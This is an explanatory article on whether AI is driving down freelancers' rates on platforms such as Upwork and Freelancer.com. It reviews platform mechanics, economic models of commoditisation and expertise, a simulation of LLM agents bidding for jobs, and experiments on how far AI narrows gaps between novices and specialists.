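# AI and the race to the bottom in online freelance markets

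## How online freelance markets work and what a race to the bottom would mean

An online freelance marketplace is a website where people and firms hire freelancers for individual contracts and the site takes a fee. Upwork, Fiverr and Freelancer.com are among the best known. Freelancers there mostly sell work they can deliver over the internet, such as translation, writing, software, design and bookkeeping. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, language models (AI systems that read and produce text) have become able to do a good part of this work. That has raised the worry that AI will start a race to the bottom, in which freelancers keep undercutting one another until pay, and possibly quality, settles at a much lower level.

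Suppose a small exporter needs a supply contract translated from German into English. A legal translator with fifteen years of experience asks $900. A generalist with decent German, no legal training and a chatbot subscription asks $250. A few years ago the cheaper translation would probably have been visibly worse, which gave the exporter a reason to pay more. If the generalist's AI-assisted draft is now nearly as good, much of that reason is gone. The remaining difference in quality still matters, since a mistranslated liability clause may do no harm until there is a lawsuit. But if enough clients take the $250 offer, the specialist has to cut her price, find clients who still care about the difference, or leave the market. It is hard to establish whether this is happening or whether specialists are losing work for some other reason, partly because of how these markets work.

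### From job post to rating

On Upwork, clients either post a job and wait for proposals or search freelancers' profiles and invite people to apply (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026, *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*). A proposal contains a price, a cover letter, answers to the client's questions and sometimes work samples. Freelancers spend tokens called Connects to send proposals. Upwork gives basic members ten Connects a month and sells more at $0.15 each. On Fiverr, freelancers list ready-made services, called Gigs, and clients browse the packages and reviews before ordering. On Freelancer.com, the client posts a job with a budget, freelancers bid, and the client picks a winner.

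Many freelancers compete for each job. Zhu, Tyson and Hui (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, collected 1.83 million job posts from Freelancer.com, dated between January 2022 and April 2024, and the 52.2 million bids on them. That is about 28 bids per job, and few clients will read that many carefully. Upwork's list of proposals initially shows the client only the opening lines of each letter and the freelancer's name, photograph, badges, hourly rate and Job Success Score, which is based partly on client feedback. The client therefore sees the price immediately, but few quality signals (anything visible before hiring that indicates skill). Clients have to open the profile to see education, past employment, the portfolio and the full work history. Freelancers can pay to "boost" a proposal into one of the top four places. Those with a paid membership can also see competitors' bids, which makes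 it easier to undercut them.

The client then messages a few applicants, negotiates and hires. Contracts are either fixed-price (61% of Siddiq and Zhang's sample) or hourly (39%). On hourly contracts, the freelancer logs time and Upwork bills the client every week. On fixed-price contracts, the client puts the money into escrow before work begins and releases it after approving the result. If the client does nothing for 14 days, the freelancer gets the money anyway. Upwork's minimums of $3 an hour and $5 a project are too low to limit undercutting in skilled work.

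Who gains when AI speeds up the work depends on the kind of contract. Suppose the legal translator used to spend 20 hours on the $900 job, earning $45 an hour, and now spends 8. At a fixed price she earns $112.50 an hour, at least until rivals with the same tools bid the price down. If she bills by the hour at $45, she now earns only $360 from the job. If competition pushes the fixed price down to $400, she still earns $50 an hour, slightly more than before, but she needs more than twice as many jobs to fill her week. The price of a job can therefore collapse while hourly earnings hold steady, so evidence about one is not enough to establish what happened to the other.

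When the contract ends, client and freelancer review each other. According to Upwork's *Leave Feedback on a Contract*, each gives a public rating of one to five stars with comments, which neither can see until both have written or 14 days have passed. Upwork has stopped asking clients for a private rating as well, so only public feedback now counts towards the Job Success Score. This change may make ratings less informative. *Reputation in the Long-Run*, a pre-ChatGPT study by Filippas and Horton, found that scores on one online marketplace had risen sharply over the years, and attributed at least 35–45% of the rise to raters lowering their standards. Raters there were candid while feedback was private, but scores began to inflate once it became public. When nearly everyone has close to five stars, a high rating does little to help a specialist stand out.

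The marketplaces earn most of their money by taking a share of what clients pay. Upwork takes between 0% and 15% from the freelancer, at a rate shown before the freelancer bids and fixed for that contract. At 10%, a freelancer has to charge $22.22 an hour to take home $20. Clients pay a fee on top, and Upwork's price guide lists the basic one as 3% to 5% in one place and up to 7.99% in another. Fiverr takes 20% of the freelancer's earnings, according to the personal-finance site NerdWallet, and Freelancer.com takes 10%, according to its help page on project fees. Memberships, boosts and Connects bring in more. For the third quarter of 2026, Upwork (2026) reported company-wide revenue of $186 million, about a fifth of the $914 million that clients spent. A marketplace therefore has mixed interests in a price war. Lower rates reduce its commission income unless clients buy more work, but Upwork,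 for example, also sells Connects to freelancers whose bids fail.

### Three ways for a specialist to lose the job

AI can cost the legal translator this contract in three quite different ways.

The exporter may paste the contract into a chatbot, skim the result and hire nobody. This is replacement, meaning that the AI does the work and no other freelancer benefits.

Or the exporter may hire the generalist, because the generalist with AI now delivers nearly what the specialist does for much less money. This is undercutting, and strictly speaking it is the only one of the three that is a race to the bottom. It depends on skill compression, which means that the difference in output between weaker and stronger workers shrinks when both use AI. It also depends on clients knowing, or at least believing, that the difference has shrunk.

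Or the exporter may want a real legal translator and be willing to pay for one, but find that all 28 proposals are fluent, well informed and tailored to the job. The freelancers wrote them with AI's help (which Upwork itself offers), so the exporter can no longer use them to tell who knows contract law. We can call this problem loss of signals. The specialist's work may be as superior as ever, but the exporter can't see that before hiring, and so chooses by price or at random.

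The distinction matters because a remedy for one problem may do nothing about another. Better skill tests would help a translator whose clients cannot tell how skilled they are, but not one whose clients have stopped hiring. A minimum rate might prevent some undercutting while giving clients one more reason to use a chatbot instead of a freelancer.

Replacement, undercutting and a loss of signals can all push rates down. If replacement removes half the translation jobs, the remaining translators will bid against each other for the other half, and prices will drop even if no newcomers using AI enter the market. A fall in rates alone is therefore weak evidence of undercutting. Changes in contracts and client satisfaction are better evidence of which process is happening. Replacement should reduce the number of contracts. Undercutting should leave many contracts in place but move them to cheaper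 freelancers, and clients should be reasonably satisfied with the work. A loss of signals may also move contracts, but more clients should end up disappointed, and some might start to treat a high price as a sign of quality when they have little else to go on. Siddiq and Zhang point out that if price comes to matter more in hiring, one still has to check whether demand has moved towards the cheap freelancers or the expensive ones.

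### What the records should show

A race to the bottom should show up most obviously as falling rates for comparable work. Average pay across a whole marketplace can rise even when those rates don't, because it also depends on the mix of jobs. If half the writing jobs are $50 blog posts and half are $500 technical reports, the average job pays $275. If clients then start producing their own blog posts with a chatbot and those jobs vanish, the average rises to $500, although no writer has had a raise. Posted hourly rates can also mislead, because they are the prices on freelancers' profiles and may stay the same while the prices people agree on fall. Most contracts in Siddiq and Zhang's sample were not hourly.

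Demand should also move towards cheaper freelancers, and the skill premium, the extra pay or demand that a more skilled worker receives, should shrink. Siddiq and Zhang, who tested for both shifts on Upwork, add that they should be stronger in the kinds of work that AI can do, since clients may turn to cheaper freelancers for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a recession.

In a race to the bottom, specialists should leave the market. Their departure is hard to observe, because a profile without new contracts may belong to someone who has given up, taken a salaried job or carried on with old clients elsewhere. Researchers who collect profiles on a single date, as Siddiq and Zhang did in March 2026, also miss everyone who had closed their account by then.

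Worse quality is the least certain of the predictions. If AI closes the gap, the cheap translation is about as good as the expensive one and clients lose nothing. Quality falls only where neither the generalist nor the client can spot the AI's mistakes, and in those cases star ratings probably won't reveal the decline.

Even if all of this appeared, it would be a race to the bottom only if something made each price cut lead to the next. Prices can also fall once and stop. Suppose AI lowers the going price of the exporter's contract from $900 to $400, and it stays there. That is hard on the specialist, but it is what usually happens when a tool makes something cheaper to produce. The price stops falling when freelancers would rather do something else, which economists call their outside option, than accept less.

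One such mechanism is the loss of signals. Clients who cannot recognise skill will offer everyone a middling price. The best freelancers find this too low and leave, which lowers the average quality of those who remain. Clients notice and offer less, and the next best leave too. This would be a true spiral, but rates could also keep falling without one. New models keep arriving, and each causes a single drop in price by letting somewhat less skilled people do the job acceptably. A chart of rates would show a long slide in both cases. If rates fell in 2023 and have been flat since, that would be strong evidence against a spiral. If they are still falling, the chart alone would not show why. Siddiq and Zhang write only that price competition "may" intensify in the long run.

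### AI exposure and difference-in-differences

Much of the research on these predictions relies on two tools. One is an AI exposure score, which estimates how much of an occupation's work a language model could speed up. Siddiq and Zhang use the version from Eloundou and colleagues (2024), which is the share of an occupation's tasks for which access to a language model alone could at least halve the time needed without reducing quality. Photography scores 0.02, accounting 0.20 and legal translation 0.80.

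The score describes what a model could do to the tasks, but not who uses the model. The translator's score is 0.80 whether a client replaces her with the model or a generalist uses it to undercut her. The score also leaves out other kinds of AI, so a photographer who loses commissions to an image generator still counts as almost unexposed. Models have become far more capable since 2024, so the scores are more reliable as a ranking of occupations than as actual shares of work.

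The other tool is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a less affected group. Take some invented figures for the average number of contracts per freelancer in a quarter:

| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal translators | 10 | 7 | −3 |
| Photographers | 8 | 7 | −1 |

Each translator lost three contracts, but each photographer also lost one, perhaps because the economy slowed. Language models hardly affect photographers' work, so AI should not be blamed for all three of the translators' lost contracts. Subtracting the photographers' change from the translators' gives an estimated effect of −2 contracts. The same method works for rates, or for the share of jobs that go to cheaper freelancers. Instead of comparing two groups, researchers can also use the whole range of exposure scores, as Siddiq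 and Zhang do, and test whether the change grows as exposure rises.

The −2 estimate assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without ChatGPT. Nobody can check this directly, so researchers look at whether the groups moved together in the years before its release. If translators had already been falling behind the other group because of older machine translation, some of the −2 would have happened without ChatGPT.

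The method can produce estimates that are far off. Zhu and colleagues used it on Freelancer.com to compare job posts that mention generative AI with all other posts, and estimated that ChatGPT's release added about 750 AI-related posts a day. But the number of such posts rose only from about 15 a day to about 29. Nearly all of the 750 comes from the drop in other posts, which numbered in the thousands and fell by more than 700 a day over the same period. The estimate assumes that AI-related posts would have fallen by the same amount without ChatGPT, which is impossible because there were only about 15 a day to begin with.

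## Economic models of what happens when skill matters less

The exporter might take the $250 translation if it is nearly as good as the $900 one. The effect on pay is harder to predict when thousands of clients can do the same. Technologies that made work easier have lowered pay in some occupations and raised it in others. Economists have several models of how this happens, most of them built to describe ordinary employment. The models' predictions about pay differ because they rest on different assumptions about which part of the work gets easier and how readily each side can walk away from a deal.

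### The commoditisation model

Labour is commoditised when the people who hire workers come to see them as interchangeable. Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson (2026) model this in *The Commoditization of Labor*, starting from two old observations. Adam Smith observed that simpler tasks raise output, and Karl Marx observed that a worker whose job anyone can do is easy to replace.

In the model a person still performs every task, so nobody loses a job to a machine. But a firm can standardise some tasks, and the result then depends on its technology and no longer on who does the work. A barista's skill decides how good a hand-made coffee is, whereas an espresso machine makes much the same coffee whoever presses the button. The output of a job, A, is

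A = z^s × ω^(1−s)

where z is the quality of the technology, ω (omega) is the worker's own ability at that job, and s is the share of tasks that the firm has standardised. When s is 0, only ability counts. When s is 1, ability makes no difference at all.

Firms advertise jobs, and unemployed workers choose which ones to apply for. When a worker and a firm meet, they learn how good the worker would be at the job, and the firm either hires the worker or keeps looking. If ability matters a lot, the firm benefits from waiting for someone excellent. As ability matters less, the firm gains less by waiting, so it lowers its hiring standards. The firm's outside option improves because it can fill an empty position quickly with almost anyone, so losing any one worker matters much less.

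That lets the firm pay less. Average pay in the model works out as

wage = (output − value of the firm's outside option) × e ÷ (1 + e)

where e measures how strongly the supply of willing workers responds to pay. Take some invented figures. Suppose e is 4, so that workers get four-fifths of what remains after the subtraction. If a worker produces $100 a day and the firm's outside option is worth $10 a day, the wage is $72. Now let standardisation raise output to $110 and the outside option to $30. The wage falls to $64, although the worker produces more than before.

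Fukui and colleagues prove that output rises and wages fall in this way for firms with very good technology that have already standardised a large share of their tasks. A firm with poor technology loses by standardising further, because its workers' know-how would have done the job better. To gauge the size of the effect, they simulate a rise in standardisation chosen to reproduce the growth of very large American firms since 1980. The largest firms raise s from 0.5 to about 0.63, their output per worker grows by more than 25%, and their wages fall by about 8%. These figures illustrate what the mechanism could do and are not measurements of its actual effect. Kim (2026), in *Discussion of “The Commoditization of Labor”*, points out that better working conditions or closer monitoring might also explain why large firms no longer pay so much more than small ones, and asks for direct evidence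 that firms have standardised more.

Fukui and colleagues find that wages go up if z rises while s stays the same, because an empty position then costs the firm more and it pays extra to fill it quickly. But a new AI system may change both, by doing the already standardised tasks better and by adding to the tasks for which the worker's skill no longer matters. So we can't tell which way pay should move just from knowing that AI has improved.

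### A client's choice between two freelancers

The same formula can describe a client comparing two freelancers who both use AI. Suppose the AI has quality z = 4, the specialist has ability ω = 4 and the generalist has ω = 1. The specialist charges $500 and the generalist $250.

| Share of tasks standardised (s) | Specialist's output | Generalist's output | Specialist's output per $100 | Generalist's output per $100 |
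|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.80 | 1.21 |

At s = 0.2 the specialist produces about 3.0 times as much as the generalist, which easily justifies charging twice as much. At s = 0.8 she produces only about 1.3 times as much, and a client who wants the most output per dollar hires the generalist. To win that client back, she has to cut her price to about $330, although her work is as good as before. The ratio of their outputs is 4^(1−s), which does not depend on z, so a better AI that leaves s unchanged makes both freelancers more productive in the same proportion and does not affect the client's choice.

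Output per dollar is a reasonable yardstick for someone buying product descriptions in bulk. The exporter needs only one contract translated, and will compare what each version is worth with what it costs. If the generalist's version is worth less in proportion to its lower output, clients sort themselves like this:

| What the specialist's work is worth to the client | Hires at s = 0.2 | Hires at s = 0.8 |
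|---|---|---|
| Under $330 | Nobody | Nobody |
| $330 to $500 | Nobody | The generalist |
| $500 to $1,030 | The specialist | The generalist |
| Over $1,030 | The specialist | The specialist |

The specialist loses the middle of her market and keeps the clients with the most at stake, but even they have a better alternative than before. If her work is worth $2,000 to a client, the most she can charge before the generalist becomes the better deal drops from about $1,590 to about $730. The generalist also gains some clients who used to hire nobody.

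The formula probably overstates how far the gap closes, because it assumes that the AI alone determines the result of every standardised task. If the AI's quality were only 2, the specialist's output would fall from about 3.5 to 2.3 as s rose from 0.2 to 0.8. That makes no sense if she can throw away a bad draft and write her own. Where she can still see what is wrong with the AI's work, she keeps some of her advantage, though experiments are needed to show how much. The example also assumes that the client can tell the two freelancers apart before hiring.

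### Do short contracts fit the model?

The example includes specialist skill built up over years, such as the fifteen years someone might spend becoming a legal translator, which the commoditisation model leaves out. Workers in the model are identical until they meet a firm, and ω measures only how well they happen to suit that job. The model can therefore show pay falling for workers in general, but it would have to be extended to show a specialist's loss relative to a generalist.

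Fukui and colleagues also assume that jobs are durable, like a position at a fast-food counter that has to be filled again when someone leaves, and expensive to create. If firms could create jobs for free, they would keep doing so until an empty one was worth nothing, and threatening to replace a worker would no longer be effective. In an appendix, they show that the main results reverse if unfilled jobs disappear immediately. Output per worker then falls as s rises, and labour's share of output goes up.

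But wages fall even in that version. Under the paper's main calibration, raising s from 0.5 to 0.8 increases labour's share from about 63% to 85%, but cuts the average wage from about 2.5 to 1.2 times the value of the worker's outside option. When ability matters, the best-suited workers produce far more than the minimum a firm will accept, and they get part of the surplus. That surplus is small when ability hardly matters, because nobody produces much more than the minimum. A specialist can therefore lose her premium even if clients have no bargaining power over her.

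The client's bargaining power depends on whether the job stays open long enough to offer it to someone else after one freelancer refuses. Even a one-off translation, which disappears once the exporter has the text, can meet that condition. On Freelancer.com, where Zhu and colleagues counted about 28 bids per job, the next candidate may be only a message away, so the client can have a strong outside option while negotiating the price of a job that will be over in a week. A company that orders blog posts every Monday is even closer to the durable job in the model. The appendix fits better when the deadline is tomorrow and only two people can do the work.

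Client entry is also a mixed case, because posting a job takes little effort but the need for the work usually comes from something expensive, such as running an export business. Clients can't profitably increase the number of contracts they need translated.

Another result of Fukui and colleagues seems more comforting for freelancers. If all firms are alike, labour's share of output stays the same however much they standardise. McDonald's can threaten to replace its workers, but they can threaten to go to Burger King, where they would be useful from the first day. Freelance clients resemble each other in this respect more than large employers do, since most of them can buy the same few AI systems, whereas a big retailer has logistics software that its rivals lack. However, the two threats cancel out exactly only because the model has as many jobs as workers. On a crowded marketplace a client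 can probably replace a freelancer faster than the freelancer can replace the client. (The 28 bids exaggerate the imbalance, because each freelancer bids on many jobs.)

Kim objects that replacing a worker may remain costly, and that easy replacement may also mean workers leave more often. The first point matters a lot for freelancers with regular clients. A translator who knows an exporter's products, customers and preferred terms saves the client from explaining them again, even if a stranger using AI could match her German.

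### Expert and inexpert tasks

Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both lost much of their routine work to computers between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks' average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks' pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43, while their number grew from 538,000 to 1.48 million. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, attribute the difference to which tasks the computers took over.

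In their theory, an occupation bundles tasks of different difficulty, and a worker must be able to do every task that remains after automation. The hardest remaining task is therefore a barrier to entry. Software took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks and left them with problems that need training to solve, so fewer people qualified and those who did earned more. For inventory clerks, software took over the harder tasks, such as working out prices, and left counting and stocking shelves. Pay fell because more people could do the job.

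The legal translator fares much better under this model than under the commoditisation model, provided that AI takes over the tasks that don't need her expertise. If it drafts the routine clauses and leaves her to decide whether a German liability term has an English equivalent, she spends her day on work that a generalist still can't do. If AI handles the legal terms as well, leaving her only the formatting and the client's emails, a generalist can replace her.

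The evidence for the theory is fairly broad. Autor and Thompson compared task descriptions for 303 American occupations in 1977 and 2018, and measured expertise by how rare and specialised the words in them were. This measure is crude, and they had to correct for cases such as "mop", which it initially rated as an expert word. They found that pay rose and employment fell in occupations that lost inexpert tasks, while the reverse happened in those that lost expert ones. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson estimate that wages rise 18% when required expertise rises by one standard deviation, a common unit for how widely occupations differ.

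The same essay applies the theory to AI and programming. Senior engineers hand routine coding, which was never the expert part of their job, to AI and have more time for design, so their wages should rise. For junior engineers, writing working code was the expert part, so their pay should fall, while people who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skill enter the field. On a freelance marketplace, cheap newcomers would then mainly hurt other low-priced programmers, and the best specialists might gain.

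Such a gain could be temporary. In Autor and Thompson's formal model, automation moves from easier to harder tasks. An occupation's wage keeps rising as AI takes over more of the supporting work, then drops suddenly when AI can do the last task that required expertise. Specialists whose rates rose in 2024 or 2025 could not have told from those rates alone how close they were to such a drop.

The theory depends on tasks being bundled into one job, and freelancing also weakens that bundle. An employer can't easily hire one accounting clerk for the difficult tenth of the job and another for the rest. A client on Upwork can pay a generalist $250 for an AI-assisted translation, then pay a legal translator for an hour to check the liability clause. The specialist's hourly rate may hold up or even rise, but she sells one hour of work instead of twenty. Some work is harder to divide this way, since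 it is easier to isolate a doubtful clause than to have someone else fix the structure of a badly designed program.

### Making a task easier without automating it

Autor and Thompson attribute lower skill requirements to the tasks that automation removes from a job. AI can also make a task easier for the person who still does it. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, treat this as a separate process called simplification. If the task is translating a legal clause into German, automation would mean that software does it and nobody else has to. Augmentation would mean that every translator does it faster by the same proportion. Simplification means that a translator needs to know less legal German to do it well.

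In their model, workers are less productive at tasks that demand more skill than they have, so simplification, which lowers those demands, helps the less skilled most. When they simulate a moderate pace of AI progress, average wages rise by 28%, and the ratio of 90th-percentile to 10th-percentile wages falls by 24%. Simplification accounts for nearly all of the fall in that ratio, while automation and augmentation produce most of the rise in average wages. The occupations that grow most are often those whose relative wages fall most, as with Autor and Thompson's inventory clerks. Verbal skills, which translators and writers rely on, lose more value than manual or mathematical ones.

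The labour market in this model is perfectly competitive, so clients have no power to hold wages down. The premium shrinks because more people can do the work. The case for falling specialist pay therefore depends less on whether short contracts resemble the jobs in Fukui and colleagues' model. This account of the change is also less gloomy, because the person who undercuts the specialist is often moving into better-paid work.

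The exact percentages deserve caution, because Althoff and Reichardt used language models to estimate how far AI simplifies each task. They checked these estimates against American job adverts. In occupations where they predicted more simplification, the expertise employers asked for followed the same trend as in other occupations until 2022, then fell relative to them. By early 2026 the difference was 0.4 standard deviations for each standard deviation of predicted simplification. Their index counts specialised vocabulary, so recruiters writing adverts with AI could explain some of the fall, but only if this affected the simplified occupations more than others. The comparison also doesn't measure what employers paid.

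The average gain also depends heavily on the cost of adopting AI. When Althoff and Reichardt include this cost, which is highest for less skilled workers, the rise in average wages shrinks from 28% to 0.3%, and the ratio of high to low earnings falls by 15% instead of 24%. Generalists who can't use the tools well aren't much of a threat to specialists. People in the model also learn by doing tasks slightly too hard for them, so if AI makes those tasks easy, fewer generalists will become specialists over time.

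The effects also depend on which tasks newcomers take up. *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) models AI tools that change which tasks people can do with their existing skills. In the model, wage inequality depends on how many workers crowd into a narrow set of tasks, and productivity depends on whether other tasks have too few workers. If AI allows a million people to offer blog posts and logos but few to certify a legal translation, rates for posts and logos could collapse while certification becomes a bottleneck.

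### When lower prices bring in more clients

Freelancers could still have plenty of work if lower prices attract enough new clients. Economists usually measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose clients buy 100 translations at $500 each, spending $50,000, and the price halves. With an elasticity of 0.5 at every price, they buy about 141 translations and spend about $35,000. With an elasticity of 1, they buy 200 and still spend $50,000, and with an elasticity of 2, they buy 400 and spend $100,000.

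Elasticity probably varies a great deal between kinds of work. The exporter needs each contract translated only once, however low the price, but an online shop with 5,000 untranslated product pages might order all of them once the price per page is low enough. The clients in the worked example who valued the specialist's work at $330 to $500 are also new demand, because they hire someone only after AI has made the generalist good enough.

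Autor and Thompson assume an elasticity above 1 throughout their model, and much of the good news for experts depends on that assumption. If demand for legal translation hardly grows when it becomes cheaper, a tool that doubles each translator's speed leaves about half of them without work, even if it automates only their easiest tasks. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that saturated demand might also explain why the number of accounting clerks fell.

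Elastic demand doesn't guarantee that existing freelancers do well, either. The number of inventory clerks nearly tripled, though cheaper labour was not the only cause, since online retail was booming. Multiplying their number by their hourly pay suggests that employers' total spending on them more than doubled, yet the average clerk earned 13% less per hour. If AI lets in enough newcomers, they can take all of the new work and still push rates down. Some of the demand that lower prices create will also go to chatbots instead of freelancers.

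### A simulated market of bidding agents

These models compare one settled state of a market with another and explain little about how bidders undercut each other in between. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulates that process with language models as freelancers. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or skips the round to train a skill. A formula, used in place of clients, allocates the work by weighing price against reputation.

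The researchers then varied whether agents could see the previous round's winning prices. Late in the simulation, winning bids averaged 71% of the client's budget when bids stayed sealed and 61% when agents could see those prices. Open prices lowered late winning bids in every version of the market tested. Agents also tended to train less when prices were open, although this effect was weaker and depended on how the reputation system worked. This combination would be worrying on a real marketplace because freelancers would be cutting their prices and neglecting their skills at the same time.

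An individual agent could gain market share by undercutting the others. In a contest between eight language models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B won the largest share of the market, 15%, with winning bids that averaged 55% of the budget. Agents bid lower when clients cared more about price. In one set of runs, where agents had more elaborate prompts, bids averaged 93% of the budget when the formula gave price little weight and 62% when it gave price a lot.

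The experiment is informative about price disclosure, which matters because Upwork shows competitors' bids to freelancers who pay for membership. It does not test whether AI starts a price war among people, because every bidder in both conditions was an AI agent and there was no market without AI to compare with. Chiu and colleagues also warn against treating the figures as forecasts. The agents had no rent to pay and no other job to take, whereas a human translator can refuse to bid below what she could earn elsewhere, or may accept almost anything because a bill is due.

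## Experiments on how far AI closes the gap between novices and specialists

Researchers can test how much of a specialist's advantage remains once everyone uses AI by giving it to some workers but not others, then comparing the gap between weaker and stronger workers in each group. Early experiments found that AI closed much of this gap, but hardly any included the kind of outsider who might undercut a specialist.

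### Early results within one occupation

*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) reports an experiment with 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers. In January and February 2023, each participant did two short writing tasks typical of their job, such as a press release or a delicate email. Half could use ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, for the second task. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the results without knowing who had used it. ChatGPT cut the average time by 40% and raised quality by 18%.

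People who had done badly on the first task gained one to two points on a seven-point scale when they used ChatGPT for the second. The best writers kept their grades and finished about ten minutes sooner. The correlation between a person's two grades was 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

But the participants added very little of their own. A third said they had submitted ChatGPT's first answer unchanged, and most of the others made only superficial edits. Noy and Zhang also had raw ChatGPT output graded, and ChatGPT users scored no higher on average. So the gap closed largely because nearly everyone handed in ChatGPT's text, which a client could have obtained without hiring anyone. The tasks were also well suited to a chatbot because they didn't require precise facts or knowledge of a particular company.

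Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, found a similar pattern in customer support over a longer period. They followed 5,172 support agents while a software company introduced an assistant that suggested replies during chats. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. The gain was 30% for less skilled and less experienced agents, while the best agents hardly got faster and the quality of their conversations fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as unassisted agents with more than six months' experience.

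According to *Verified, not generated* (2026), which reviews why AI levels performance in some studies and not in others, the assistant passed successful agents' methods on to beginners because it had learned from those agents' conversations. Freelance specialists may be in a similar position to the successful agents if much of their field's best work is on the internet, where AI companies can train on it. Specialists whose best work is in confidential contracts may have more protection.

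Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, ran their experiment in 2023 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). About half of them worked through 18 tasks for launching a new shoe, from brainstorming to writing a press release. Those with GPT-4 worked about 25% faster, and graders rated their answers roughly 30% higher. Consultants in the lower half of a preliminary test improved by 31% and those in the upper half by 11%, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). (The 2023 working paper gave 43% and 17%, and people still quote those figures.)

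These percentages probably overstate the difference between the two halves. They compare AI users' scores with their own earlier scores, and people who did unusually badly on one test tend to do better on the next even without AI. Noy and Zhang avoided this problem by comparing ChatGPT users with a control group that had also done two tasks.

### The missing outsiders

BCG hires about 1% of its applicants, so even the "weaker" consultants were very good. The support agents and professional writers were also already working in the jobs studied. These experiments therefore show AI helping weaker professionals catch up with stronger ones. For novices to undercut specialists, AI has to help untrained people catch up with trained ones, which may be much harder.

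Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *AI and jobs* and found that over 70% of experiments used simple tasks with clear goals. Novices usually gained more from AI than experienced workers on these tasks. On complex tasks, the evidence was mixed on whether weaker or stronger workers gained more.

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of people in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* In late 2025 they recruited 1,174 Argentine adults, some with little or no education beyond high school and others who had completed more than half of a degree or a similar course. Each participant got an email from an imaginary boss and had to work out from several documents what was going wrong in a business, then reply with a proposed solution. A randomly chosen group could use an AI assistant based on GPT-4.1.

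Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher. If scores followed a bell curve, the average member of that group did better than about 71% of the less educated group. With AI, the difference fell by about three-quarters, to 0.14. Both groups improved a lot, and the more educated group kept a small lead partly because they wrote more detailed prompts. When everyone then answered questions about the case without AI, participants who had used AI earlier did no worse than those who hadn't, but a gap of 0.20 reappeared between the two education groups.

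The Argentine experiment is better evidence for undercutting than the earlier studies, but its two groups differed in education, not specialisation. The researchers deliberately chose a task that needed no expert knowledge, and nobody in either group had trained for it. The experiment therefore didn't test the kind of advantage a legal translator has over educated people in general.

### Outsiders against specialists

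An experiment at IG, a British financial technology company, comes much closer. *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) compared staff who regularly wrote web articles as part of their job with two groups of outsiders, and gave some participants AI tools. The regular writers were 12 web analysts, and the outsiders were 26 marketing specialists and 40 technology specialists, such as programmers and data scientists, according to SUFE's *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, an article on a university website. Everyone outlined an article on investing and then wrote it.

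*Hitting the ‘GenAI wall’* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) reports that without AI, the analysts wrote clearly better outlines than either group of outsiders. With AI, there was no significant difference between the three groups' outlines. On the full article, marketing specialists with AI again did about as well as the analysts, but the technology specialists did not.

The technology specialists' editing was part of the problem. They preferred short, direct text, so they cut the AI's marketing language, made articles too short for search engines and removed lines inviting the reader to sign up or buy. One data scientist admitted to adding "random stuff" to make the article sound more like marketing. Some specialists might have scored higher if they had left the draft alone, as many of Noy and Zhang's participants did.

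The experiment included only 12 analysts. If the researchers split them evenly, about six worked with AI and six without, and a comparison of so few people can easily miss a real difference. The finding that outsiders "matched" the analysts is therefore weaker than the finding that the technology specialists fell short. Still, the pattern suggests that a specialist's first competitors will be people in closely related fields. For example, a general translator with a chatbot would be a more serious threat to a legal translator than a programmer with the same chatbot, because the general translator already knows a lot of what the legal translator knows.

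The gap also depends on how people use AI. *Harnessing Abundance* (2026) describes an advertising experiment in which non-experts who asked a language model for feedback on their ideas caught up with experts. Experts who let the model write the ad did worse than experts who worked without it. So the way specialists use AI can reduce their advantage, even when AI hasn't improved outsiders' work.

The evidence on programming is mixed. Cruces and colleagues cite three field experiments with 4,867 developers, in which an AI coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26% and helped less experienced developers most. They also cite a 2026 study of more than 160,000 developers, in which experienced developers gained most and beginners gained little. Both studies compare programmers with each other, so neither shows whether a client could replace a programmer with an amateur.

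Dell'Acqua and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment on law exams, AI helped the weakest students enormously and made the strongest do worse. A later trial used o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons through a problem before answering. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) reports that students with lower grades again improved more, but the stronger ones did no worse. The tasks differed, so the model may not explain the change. The participants were also all law students, whereas the cheap translator in the exporter's case has no legal training.

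Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) compared AI directly with trained fiction writers, with no generalists involved. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, 28 writers who had or were pursuing graduate degrees in creative writing competed against three language models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. When the models worked only from prompts, expert judges preferred the human version 82.7% of the time. When the models were also trained on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI version 62% of the time. The 131 ordinary readers preferred the AI version in both cases. Passages in this line of research are short, at most 450 words in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), so a specialist may keep more of an advantage when writing a whole book.

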